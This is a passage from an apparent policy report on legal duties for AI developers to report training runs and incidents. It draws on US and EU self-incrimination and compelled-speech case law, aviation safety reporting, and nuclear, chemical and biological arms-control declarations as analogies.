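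A duty can also make developers' results comparable. If ten developers each publish their eight best results out of 50, there may be no test that all ten report. A rule that named three tests would give readers results on the same three tests from every developer, including those that did badly. Neither the EU's notice nor SB 53 does this, because the notice requires only a compute figure and SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests.

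An early notice is also easier to give honestly than a later report on the same model. A developer that chooses when to announce a model will usually wait until launch, when it knows how good the model is. An EU notice is often due before training starts, when the developer has no disappointing or alarming results to hide. Drug companies similarly register trials before they know whether the drug works.

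On the other hand, a duty may suppress public detail, as the tax rule did, and discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer that must report such capabilities but does not have to look for them can skip the tests and truthfully say it has nothing to report. SB 53 limits this only in part, because a large developer chooses which tests to promise in its framework. The EU requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models, but that requirement comes with the classification that follows a notice, so a developer that hides a model from the Commission can also avoid the tests.

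## Can the law compel a company to report its own breach?

The law can usually compel a company to report its own breach. Neither the United States nor the EU gives a company a general right to withhold facts because they would expose it to a penalty, although the people who run the company have more protection. The European Commission cannot, however, make a company admit that it broke the law. In the United States, the right to free speech also limits what a government can make a developer publish.

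The rules on self-incrimination matter little for today's compute notices, which report something lawful. They would matter if a legislature banned very large training runs or models with certain hacking abilities.

### Registers for people who have broken the law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In the 1960s the Supreme Court applied this privilege against self-incrimination to several laws that made people register with the authorities.

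In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside orders for two alleged members of the Communist Party to register with the Attorney General. Each day's delay could bring a $10,000 fine, five years in prison or both. The form required them to admit membership, and prosecutors could use that admission under at least two criminal statutes. The act offered partial immunity, but the Court insisted on complete protection. The government argued that it had already found the two to be members, so it would learn nothing new from the form. The Court replied that the privilege against self-incrimination does not depend on what the government already knows. Justice Clark recalled that in 1948, as Attorney General, he had warned that an earlier version of the law might compel self-incrimination and predicted that no organisation would register voluntarily.

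*Marchetti v. United States* (1968) concerned a federal tax on gambling. Anyone who took bets had to pay $50 a year, register with the tax authorities and list their employees. Nearly every state banned gambling, and tax offices had to give prosecutors the names of those who had paid. The Court rejected its earlier reasoning that a gambler could avoid self-incrimination by not gambling, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects the guilty as well as the innocent. The Court left the tax in place, but the government could not punish Marchetti for failing to register. By the same logic, a government could not defend an AI notice requirement by saying that the developer need not have trained the model.

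A duty to report banned models would fall almost entirely on offenders. The closest parallel is the gun registration duty in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). Federal law required people to register weapons such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns unless they had acquired them in line with the act's other rules, so the duty fell mainly on people who had already broken those rules. The Court described the registration questions as aimed at a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". It left the statute in place because a few innocent people also had to register, such as someone who found a lost gun, but it made the privilege against self-incrimination a full defence.

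The U.S. Supreme Court treated car accidents differently. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a California law that required drivers in an accident to stop and give their name and address. The state had charged Jonathan Byers with unsafe overtaking as well as failing to stop, and he argued that stopping would have incriminated him. Four justices replied that the duty applied to all drivers and that many accidents involve no crime. Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote for different reasons. Justice Black argued in dissent that the case was no different from the earlier ones, because a driver who damages property has very likely broken some traffic law.

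The duty to report an AI incident is closer to the one in Byers's case than to the one in Haynes's, because it covers every developer in a class and an incident does not have to involve an offence. But Byers had to give only a name and address, while SB 53 requires developers to describe what happened.

A legislature could make the duty to report training runs more like the accident rule by setting the reporting threshold well below the level at which the ban begins. If developers had to report every run above 10^26 FLOP and the ban began at 10^27, most notices would describe lawful runs. A developer that had used 2 × 10^27 would still incriminate itself by reporting, but the duty would no longer apply only to offenders.

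### Keeping the report and limiting its use

In *Marchetti*, the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to preserve the gambling register by restricting how prosecutors used it. The Court refused because Congress had clearly wanted prosecutors to have the information, and only Congress could change that.

Congress changed the firearms law after *Haynes*. According to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), it barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of any offence committed before or at the time of filing. It also dropped the duty to register for people who already held an unregistered weapon, who now cannot register it at all. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). The change worked largely because Congress stopped asking lawbreakers to come forward. The register now relies on lawful makers and sellers applying before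 they make or transfer a weapon, which is closer to a licence than to a notification rule.

Federal water-pollution law required anyone in charge of a facility to report an oil spill immediately, and it barred the use of that report in a criminal case against them. After L. O. Ward, an Oklahoma oil operator, reported a spill, the Coast Guard imposed a $500 penalty. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Supreme Court held that this penalty was civil, so the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply. A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI by requiring reports, imposing civil fines, as SB 53 already does, and barring criminal prosecution based on what the developer reported.

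### Companies and their officers

Companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Randy Braswell ran a business in his own name from 1965 to 1980, then incorporated it. When a grand jury demanded his companies' records, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that someone who holds a company's records cannot refuse on that ground. Braswell would have won if he had never incorporated, according to the encyclopedia entry *Braswell v. United States 487 U.S. 99 (1988)*. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that corporations are denied the privilege so that the government can regulate them, and that an exception would easily defeat that purpose.

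Officers keep some personal protection. Prosecutors may use the records against Braswell, but they may not tell a jury that he produced them. An officer can also refuse to give self-incriminating spoken testimony. A head of research who had ordered a banned training run could probably refuse to sign the notice, but the company would still have to file it. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a case about written questions in a civil suit, the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who can answer without incriminating themselves.

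An individual's refusal can still delay a report. In a small company, the few people who know how much compute a model took may be the ones who face prosecution. Others can compile the figure from the logs, but a regulator may have to wait for it. If the law punishes only the company, its staff don't face criminal charges and this problem mostly disappears.

### The EU's line between facts and admissions

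EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In the 1980s the European Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals company, of fixing the price of plastics and sent it questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove an infringement. But the Commission has to prove the infringement itself, so it cannot demand answers that amount to an admission. The Court let it ask about the circumstances of producers' meetings and who attended. It struck out a question about the steps Orkem had taken to support price increases, because answering would have meant admitting to the agreement.

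The AI Act gives the Commission similar powers to request information, so EU courts would probably apply the same rule. Suppose the AI Office thinks a developer sent its notice too late:

| Request to the developer | Likely result under *Orkem* |
|---|---|
| Send the training logs and the planning documents | It must comply |
| How many chips did the run use, and for how long? | It must answer |
| When did staff first estimate that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP? | It probably must answer, although the date could prove the breach |
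| Why did you break your duty to notify? | It can refuse |

This protection is narrow. A well-drafted request can obtain almost everything the Commission needs and leave it to draw the conclusion.

It is less clear how *Orkem* would apply to a notice under a ban. "The run took 2 × 10^27 FLOP" is a fact, which suggests that a company could be required to report it. But if exceeding 10^27 FLOP were the whole offence, the same sentence would also be an admission. *Orkem* concerned replies to an investigator, so it does not settle whether a standing duty to report can require such a statement.

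### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment, unlike the privilege against self-incrimination, protects companies as well as people. It can restrict a law that forces a company to speak, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
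- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. The government can require a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

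The choice of test often decides the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny instead and blocked the reporting rules. The law required companies to report on disputed subjects, such as hate speech and misinformation, using categories chosen by the state. The judges suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

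Scientific disagreement about a risk, like political controversy, can be an obstacle to compulsory warnings. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate for this reason. Yet the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. A developer that disputes claims about catastrophic AI risk could cite the cancer cases, and a state could cite the phone case in response.

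### xAI's challenge

xAI is testing these rules in a case against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics, including who owns the data, how large the datasets are and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and would force it to reveal trade secrets.

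In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to extracts from his decision published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, and found xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

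The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test when a law gives people accurate information about a product. The disclosure duty remains in force. Because the appeal concerns only temporary relief, even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional question open.

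The summaries published so far are brief. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. This lack of detail weakens the claim that the law makes companies reveal valuable secrets, but it also lets xAI question how much the summaries help customers.

### A confidential notice and a published risk assessment

A requirement to report training compute is easier to defend than a requirement to report a risk assessment, because a developer can calculate the figure without taking a position on whether AI is dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, a category that the state defined. These summaries more closely resemble the reports in *X Corp.* In California's favour, developers write their own safety frameworks and choose their own tests, so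 much of what they publish describes existing policies.

Confidentiality reduces the problem but does not remove it. A notice sent only to an agency reveals nothing to competitors and does not make a company criticise its own product in public. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content, even though the state would have received the assessments on request and kept them confidential.

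If a notice is confidential, the state also loses one of its better arguments, that the notice is commercial speech. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them, and no customer sees a confidential notice. The state would have to rely instead on the long practice of requiring businesses to file tax returns, accident reports and similar records. That argument is strong when a company must report a compute figure and weaker when an agency form requires it to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

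For self-incrimination, it makes little difference whether the public can read a notice. The important question is whether prosecutors can use it.

### Reporting without punishment

Aviation regulators limit punishment to encourage people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but no national system existed to pass on the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

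Reporting is voluntary. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The FAA's guidance limits this protection to inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and to pilots whom the FAA has not found in violation during the previous five years.

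A similar rule for AI would suit a ban on capabilities better than a ban on large training runs, because a developer may discover only during testing that its model can carry out a prohibited cyberattack but is unlikely to use 10^27 FLOP by accident. The immunity could protect the developer from a penalty without letting it keep or use the model.

Two features of the aviation system would be hard to copy. Removing names from reports protects pilots because thousands of them fly similar routes, but so few companies train frontier models that an account of one unusual incident could identify the developer. NASA also has no power to punish pilots, whereas the AI Office both receives notices and enforces the Act. A legislature would need to have a separate body receive the reports or bar the regulator from using them in enforcement.

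Leniency for developers that confess also weakens a ban. If the penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is one in five, a developer that stays silent pays 20 on average, so it will confess only if confessing costs less, say 15. But this also lowers the expected cost of breaking the ban from 20 to 15, so a developer that would gain 18 from the banned model now has reason to train it. A large enough fine for failing to report would make the discount unnecessary, provided the authority could collect it.

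Limiting immunity to accidents, as the FAA does, keeps the full penalty for deliberate breaches. However, a developer that expects forgiveness may take less care to avoid producing a banned capability. Immunity for accidents would also give a developer that broke the ban deliberately no reason to come forward. Competition authorities offer immunity for deliberate price-fixing, but usually only to the first cartel member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that trained a banned model alone would have no partner who could report it, though its employees still could.

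## How do arms control declarations work when inspectors check them?

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds, builds or plans, made to an inspectorate or to its treaty partners. Inspectors compare it with what they find. If they find something the state should have listed but did not, the state has broken its obligations, and nobody has to prove what the thing was for. But inspectors first have to find it, and in most of the well-known cases, foreign intelligence, the state's defeat in a war or a change of government helped them do so.

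The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declarations of nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declarations of chemical weapons and of industrial chemicals that could be used to make them.

### What a state tells the IAEA

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Nearly all these agreements follow the same model:

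1. The state sends an initial report listing its nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium. It has 30 days from the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
2. It then sends regular accounting reports. These record material that enters or leaves each facility, and the result of each physical stocktaking.
3. It describes the design of each facility, including where material is stored and how it moves through the plant, so that inspectors know where to measure it and where to put cameras and seals.
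4. Inspectors visit. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, take samples and check the seals they left last time.

The model agreement, which the IAEA drew up with its member states, limits the agency to requiring the minimum information it needs. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. AI developers that worry about trade secrets might accept a similar arrangement for training logs.

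The accounting reports let inspectors calculate how much material is missing:

M = (B + R − S) − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, R the amount received or produced, S the amount shipped out or used up, and E the amount that inspectors and operators measure at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should end with 520 kg. If the measured amount is 517 kg, 3 kg is missing.

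The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A 3 kg gap in a plant's accounts is less than that and may be only measurement error. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. Compute accounting has the same weakness at very large data centres, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of compute.

Inspectors don't have to open every container. If a store has N containers and a state would have to empty d of them to obtain enough for a bomb, the number to check is approximately

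n = N × (1 − p^(1/d))

where p is the acceptable chance of missing every empty one. With 100 containers holding 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four. To keep the chance of missing all four at or below 10%, inspectors would have to check 44 containers. But they cannot take a sample from a store they don't know about.

### When a state must report a new facility

The safeguards agreement leaves the date for reporting a new facility to a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. The 1976 version of the relevant rule, Code 3.1, required notice "normally no later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That left inspectors too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s the IAEA changed the rule. A state must now report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

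Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2030 to build an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. It plans to bring in the first uranium on 1 January 2035. The government would have until 5 July 2034 to give notice under the old rule, and by then the plant might be almost complete. The new rule would make the deadline four and a half years earlier.

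Iran's case showed why the date mattered. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still under the 180-day rule and had not yet brought uranium to the plant, so failing to report the construction was not in itself a breach. It had, however, breached its agreement by importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without reporting it. In February 2003 Iran accepted the new version of Code 3.1 in an exchange of letters with the IAEA.

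In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day rule. On 21 September 2009 it disclosed that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had found the plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so its notice was early under the old rule. Under the new rule it was about two years late, even if Iran decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it said. An IAEA report quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* found the delay "inconsistent with its obligations".

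Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the new rule. This argument is weak because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, national legislatures do not have to ratify Subsidiary Arrangements. New Paradigms Forum adds that Iran and the IAEA had made a binding agreement that neither could change alone.

The date Iran gave for its decision helped its case because it fell after Iran had dropped the new rule. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran replied that it had first prepared the site for other uses. Inspectors can see when uranium arrives at a plant, but only the government knows when it decided to build the plant. The EU requires a developer to notify once it can foresee crossing the threshold, which also brings notice forward but makes the date harder to check.

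Iran and the Western powers never agreed on what Fordow was for. US officials said that a plant with about 3,000 centrifuges was too small to fuel power stations but large enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said it needed a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. The presence of centrifuges did not show the plant's purpose, because they can make both reactor fuel and highly enriched uranium for weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021) explains. The IAEA could still find that Iran had failed to notify it about the plant without deciding what the plant was for.

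The dispute continued after that finding. In 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the new rule (UN Security Council, 2011). Iran accepted it again under the 2015 nuclear deal (South Asian Voices, *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*), but stopped applying it in 2021. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, the IAEA saw on satellite images in December 2023 that Iran had broken ground for a new reactor, and Iran maintained that only the older rule bound it. In June 2026 the IAEA Board again stressed in a resolution that Iran was legally obliged to apply the new rule (IAEA, 2026).

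### A declared plant that nobody has inspected

In June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, before inspectors had visited the plant. Inspectors still had not visited it in November 2026, when the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

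Iran has also kept inspectors out of the sites that were bombed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The bombing gives Iran a reason to withhold precise locations, which would help anyone planning another air strike. But without a visit, the IAEA has nothing to compare the declaration with.

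### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a safeguards agreement from 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider access.

Iraq at first denied having a secret enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large equipment for separating uranium isotopes, and in July Iraq admitted that it had worked on several enrichment methods. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in undeclared buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

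A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Iraq's earlier reports were largely correct but badly incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but to test completeness they have to look for undeclared items in places the state may never have mentioned.

The IAEA acknowledged in a booklet on its safeguards that it had until then focused mainly on what states declared. By 1994 it was working to change this. A report for the US Department of Energy (Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues, 1994) described a programme based on the recognition that safeguards must also give assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

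In 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples pointed instead to several operations over three years. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had detected a false declaration with their own measurements, but they could not find out how much plutonium was missing.

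The IAEA could make some improvements under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which extends both what a state must declare and where inspectors can go. A state that adopts it must also report:

- uranium mines
- factories that make sensitive equipment, such as centrifuge parts
- research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material
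- every building on a nuclear site
- its general plans for the next ten years.

Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

The wider questions can lead a state to report its own violations. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier. This breached its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council, since the amount was tiny and South Korea had cooperated.

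Additional Protocols are voluntary, so they are least likely to bind the states that most need checking. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran applied its protocol only provisionally, from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and never ratified it.

Even with a protocol, inspectors can't prove that a country has no hidden plant. If they find no sign of one, and no sign that declared material has gone missing, the IAEA draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It reviews this conclusion every year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) reported that the agency could no longer reach it for one country.

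### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons completely. A state that joins must declare any chemical weapons it holds, where they are and how much of each agent it has within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for that state. It must also declare its chemical weapons production plants and submit a plan for destroying the stockpile.

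A new member can declare weapons that the treaty bans without admitting to a breach. It must destroy them under inspection, but it faces no penalty for having owned them when it joined. Leaving any out of the declaration is a violation. This arrangement avoids much of the problem with a duty to report a banned AI model, where the report itself would expose the developer to punishment.

Many of the same chemicals have ordinary uses, so states must also send yearly declarations about their chemical industry. These cover the past year's activity and, for the most sensitive chemicals, plans for the next. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a category for other organic chemicals.

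| Class | Example | Yearly quantity above which a site must be declared | Yearly quantity above which it can face routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for testing protection | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard agent | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
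| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a weapon | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The limits are lowest for the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. A state must declare a plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year, but the plant does not face routine inspection. Inspectors may visit a plant that makes 250 tonnes, at 120 hours' notice. They check the plant against its declaration and look for any sign that it is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

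Routine inspections cover declared sites. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours to admit inspectors to the site. It can also cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

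No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. A government that requested one would have to reveal some of what it knew, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. It might also expect the other state to request one in return.

### Syria

In August 2013, a suspected chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence estimates cited in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). Syria joined the Convention on 14 September to avert American air strikes. The Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, and Syria submitted its initial declaration on 24 October, as B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013) reported.

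Syria's declaration led to disarmament. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that ships took out of the country in 2014, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The declaration was also false. Inspectors found gaps and contradictions in it, and Syria amended it repeatedly, for example to add a plant for making the poison ricin. From 2014 the OPCW recorded 26 outstanding issues, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

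In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. By then the members had doubted Syria's declaration for about seven years. President Bashar al-Assad's government kept its hidden weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Syria's new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these and judged that Syria may have needed to declare at least four. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared before the inspectors arrived, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

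In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, including some rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's envoy told the Security Council that the government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Britain's delegate called the weapons further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries, while Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame.

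Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The UN's disarmament chief confirmed to the Security Council that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions.

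The OPCW had already restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July, as reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), without waiting for a complete declaration. In early November, OPCW inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, so the list of declared items is likely to grow again.

### Libya

Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, publicly gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a larger quantity of chemical weapons ingredients and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors verified the declared stocks, and Libya began to destroy them.

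After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported a further stock of mustard agent, including several hundred filled artillery shells. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that these were chemical weapons that Libya should have declared. Libya, which other governments had held up as a model of disarmament, had kept the filled shells out of its declaration for more than seven years. It finished destroying its mustard agent in 2014.

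### Does an undeclared item prove a violation?

Failing to declare an item is a violation in itself when the rules name that item. Inspectors did not have to show what Gaddafi meant to do with his undeclared chemical shells, or whether Iran's Fordow plant would have enriched uranium for fuel or for bombs. Not having to prove intent helps more with equipment such as centrifuges, which have lawful uses, than with filled chemical shells, whose purpose is obvious. An AI training run also has many possible uses, so a duty to report runs above a set amount of compute would let a regulator establish a violation without proving what the developer intended.

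Hiding a facility breaks a reporting rule only once the deadline for declaring it has passed. Code 3.1 of Iran's safeguards arrangements required it to declare a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so Iran could keep the large plant at Natanz secret until then without breaking the rule. An AI law that required notice only at launch would likewise let a developer keep a model secret until launch.

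Chlorine is harder to list because cities use it to purify water and armies have used it as a weapon. The Convention does not include it in any schedule. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria to declare all its chemical weapons, including sarin and any chlorine not meant for permitted purposes. Inspectors needed only to find an undeclared stock of sarin, but for chlorine they also needed evidence of what Syria intended to do with it, such as the remains of a bomb.

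The cases differ most in how the missing items came to light.

| Case | What the state left out | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | An enrichment programme | Inspectors gained wide access after a military defeat |
| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium from several operations | Inspectors took samples at a declared site |
| Iran, 2002 | The Natanz plant, not yet reportable | An opposition group revealed it |
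| Iran, 2009 | The Fordow plant | Foreign intelligence services found it, and Iran reported it shortly before they announced it |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment experiments | The government reported them |
| Libya, 2011 | Mustard agent and filled shells | A new government reported them |
| Syria, from 2014 | Weapons, chemicals and sites | Inspectors noticed contradictions, and a new government later gave them access |

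Ordinary inspection exposed North Korea's false declaration and raised serious doubts about Syria's. In both countries the hidden activity had left evidence that contradicted the declaration, such as particles in a North Korean plant or conflicting details in Syrian documents. Inspectors found no such contradiction in Libya, where the hidden shells were stored apart from the declared stocks, which matched the declaration.

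## What are declarations worth when nobody inspects?

A declaration that nobody inspects is most reliable when the state making it benefits from telling the truth. Russia still promises to tell the United States before it tests a long-range missile, because the Americans might mistake an unexpected launch for an attack. A state with a secret weapons programme has no such reason to be honest. The Soviet Union sent other governments yearly reports on its biological research while running an illegal biological weapons programme.

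### Yearly returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Convention therefore has no inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW.

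In 1986 the members agreed to send one another information every year instead, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They call the system confidence-building measures, and the yearly reports are known as returns. In 1991 they added questions about biological defence research and past weapons programmes, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) recounts. This small UN office collects the returns. The forms now ask about:

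- laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, and national programmes of biological defence research
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- how the state encourages scientists to publish their research
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- factories that make vaccines.

A return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A state can tick a box for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare".

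The commitment is political rather than legal, and states face no penalty for ignoring it. Before 2021, fewer than half the members sent a return in any year. The number rose to a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership, according to a briefing at the United Nations (2025). By mid-August 2025 another 102 returns had arrived, 67 of them on time. States made about 35% of these public and restricted the rest to other governments. Thirty-five members had never sent a return, down from 62 in 2020.

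Few people seem to read the returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the UN office surveyed about 60 of the officials who prepare them. About four (7%) said they regularly read other states' returns, and 29% said they never did. The office has no mandate to analyse the returns and no budget to translate them. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) also lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

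The forms have also changed little since 1991. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol collapsed in 2001, and a working group that began after the 2022 review conference is trying again. By 18 August 2026 it had provisionally agreed about 91% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, so any member can block the remaining text, and Russia wants it to consider a Russian proposal for reporting on military laboratories abroad. The group's last scheduled session begins on 7 December. The European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold much more easily, because it doesn't need developers' consent.

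### What the Soviet returns left out

In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told Congress in a report that the Soviet Union had maintained an offensive biological weapons programme since the 1930s. He welcomed the Soviet declarations but concluded that illegal work was continuing and that the declarations left out some of the sites involved. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, quoted the report in a newsletter from UNIDIR (1991), the UN's disarmament research institute.

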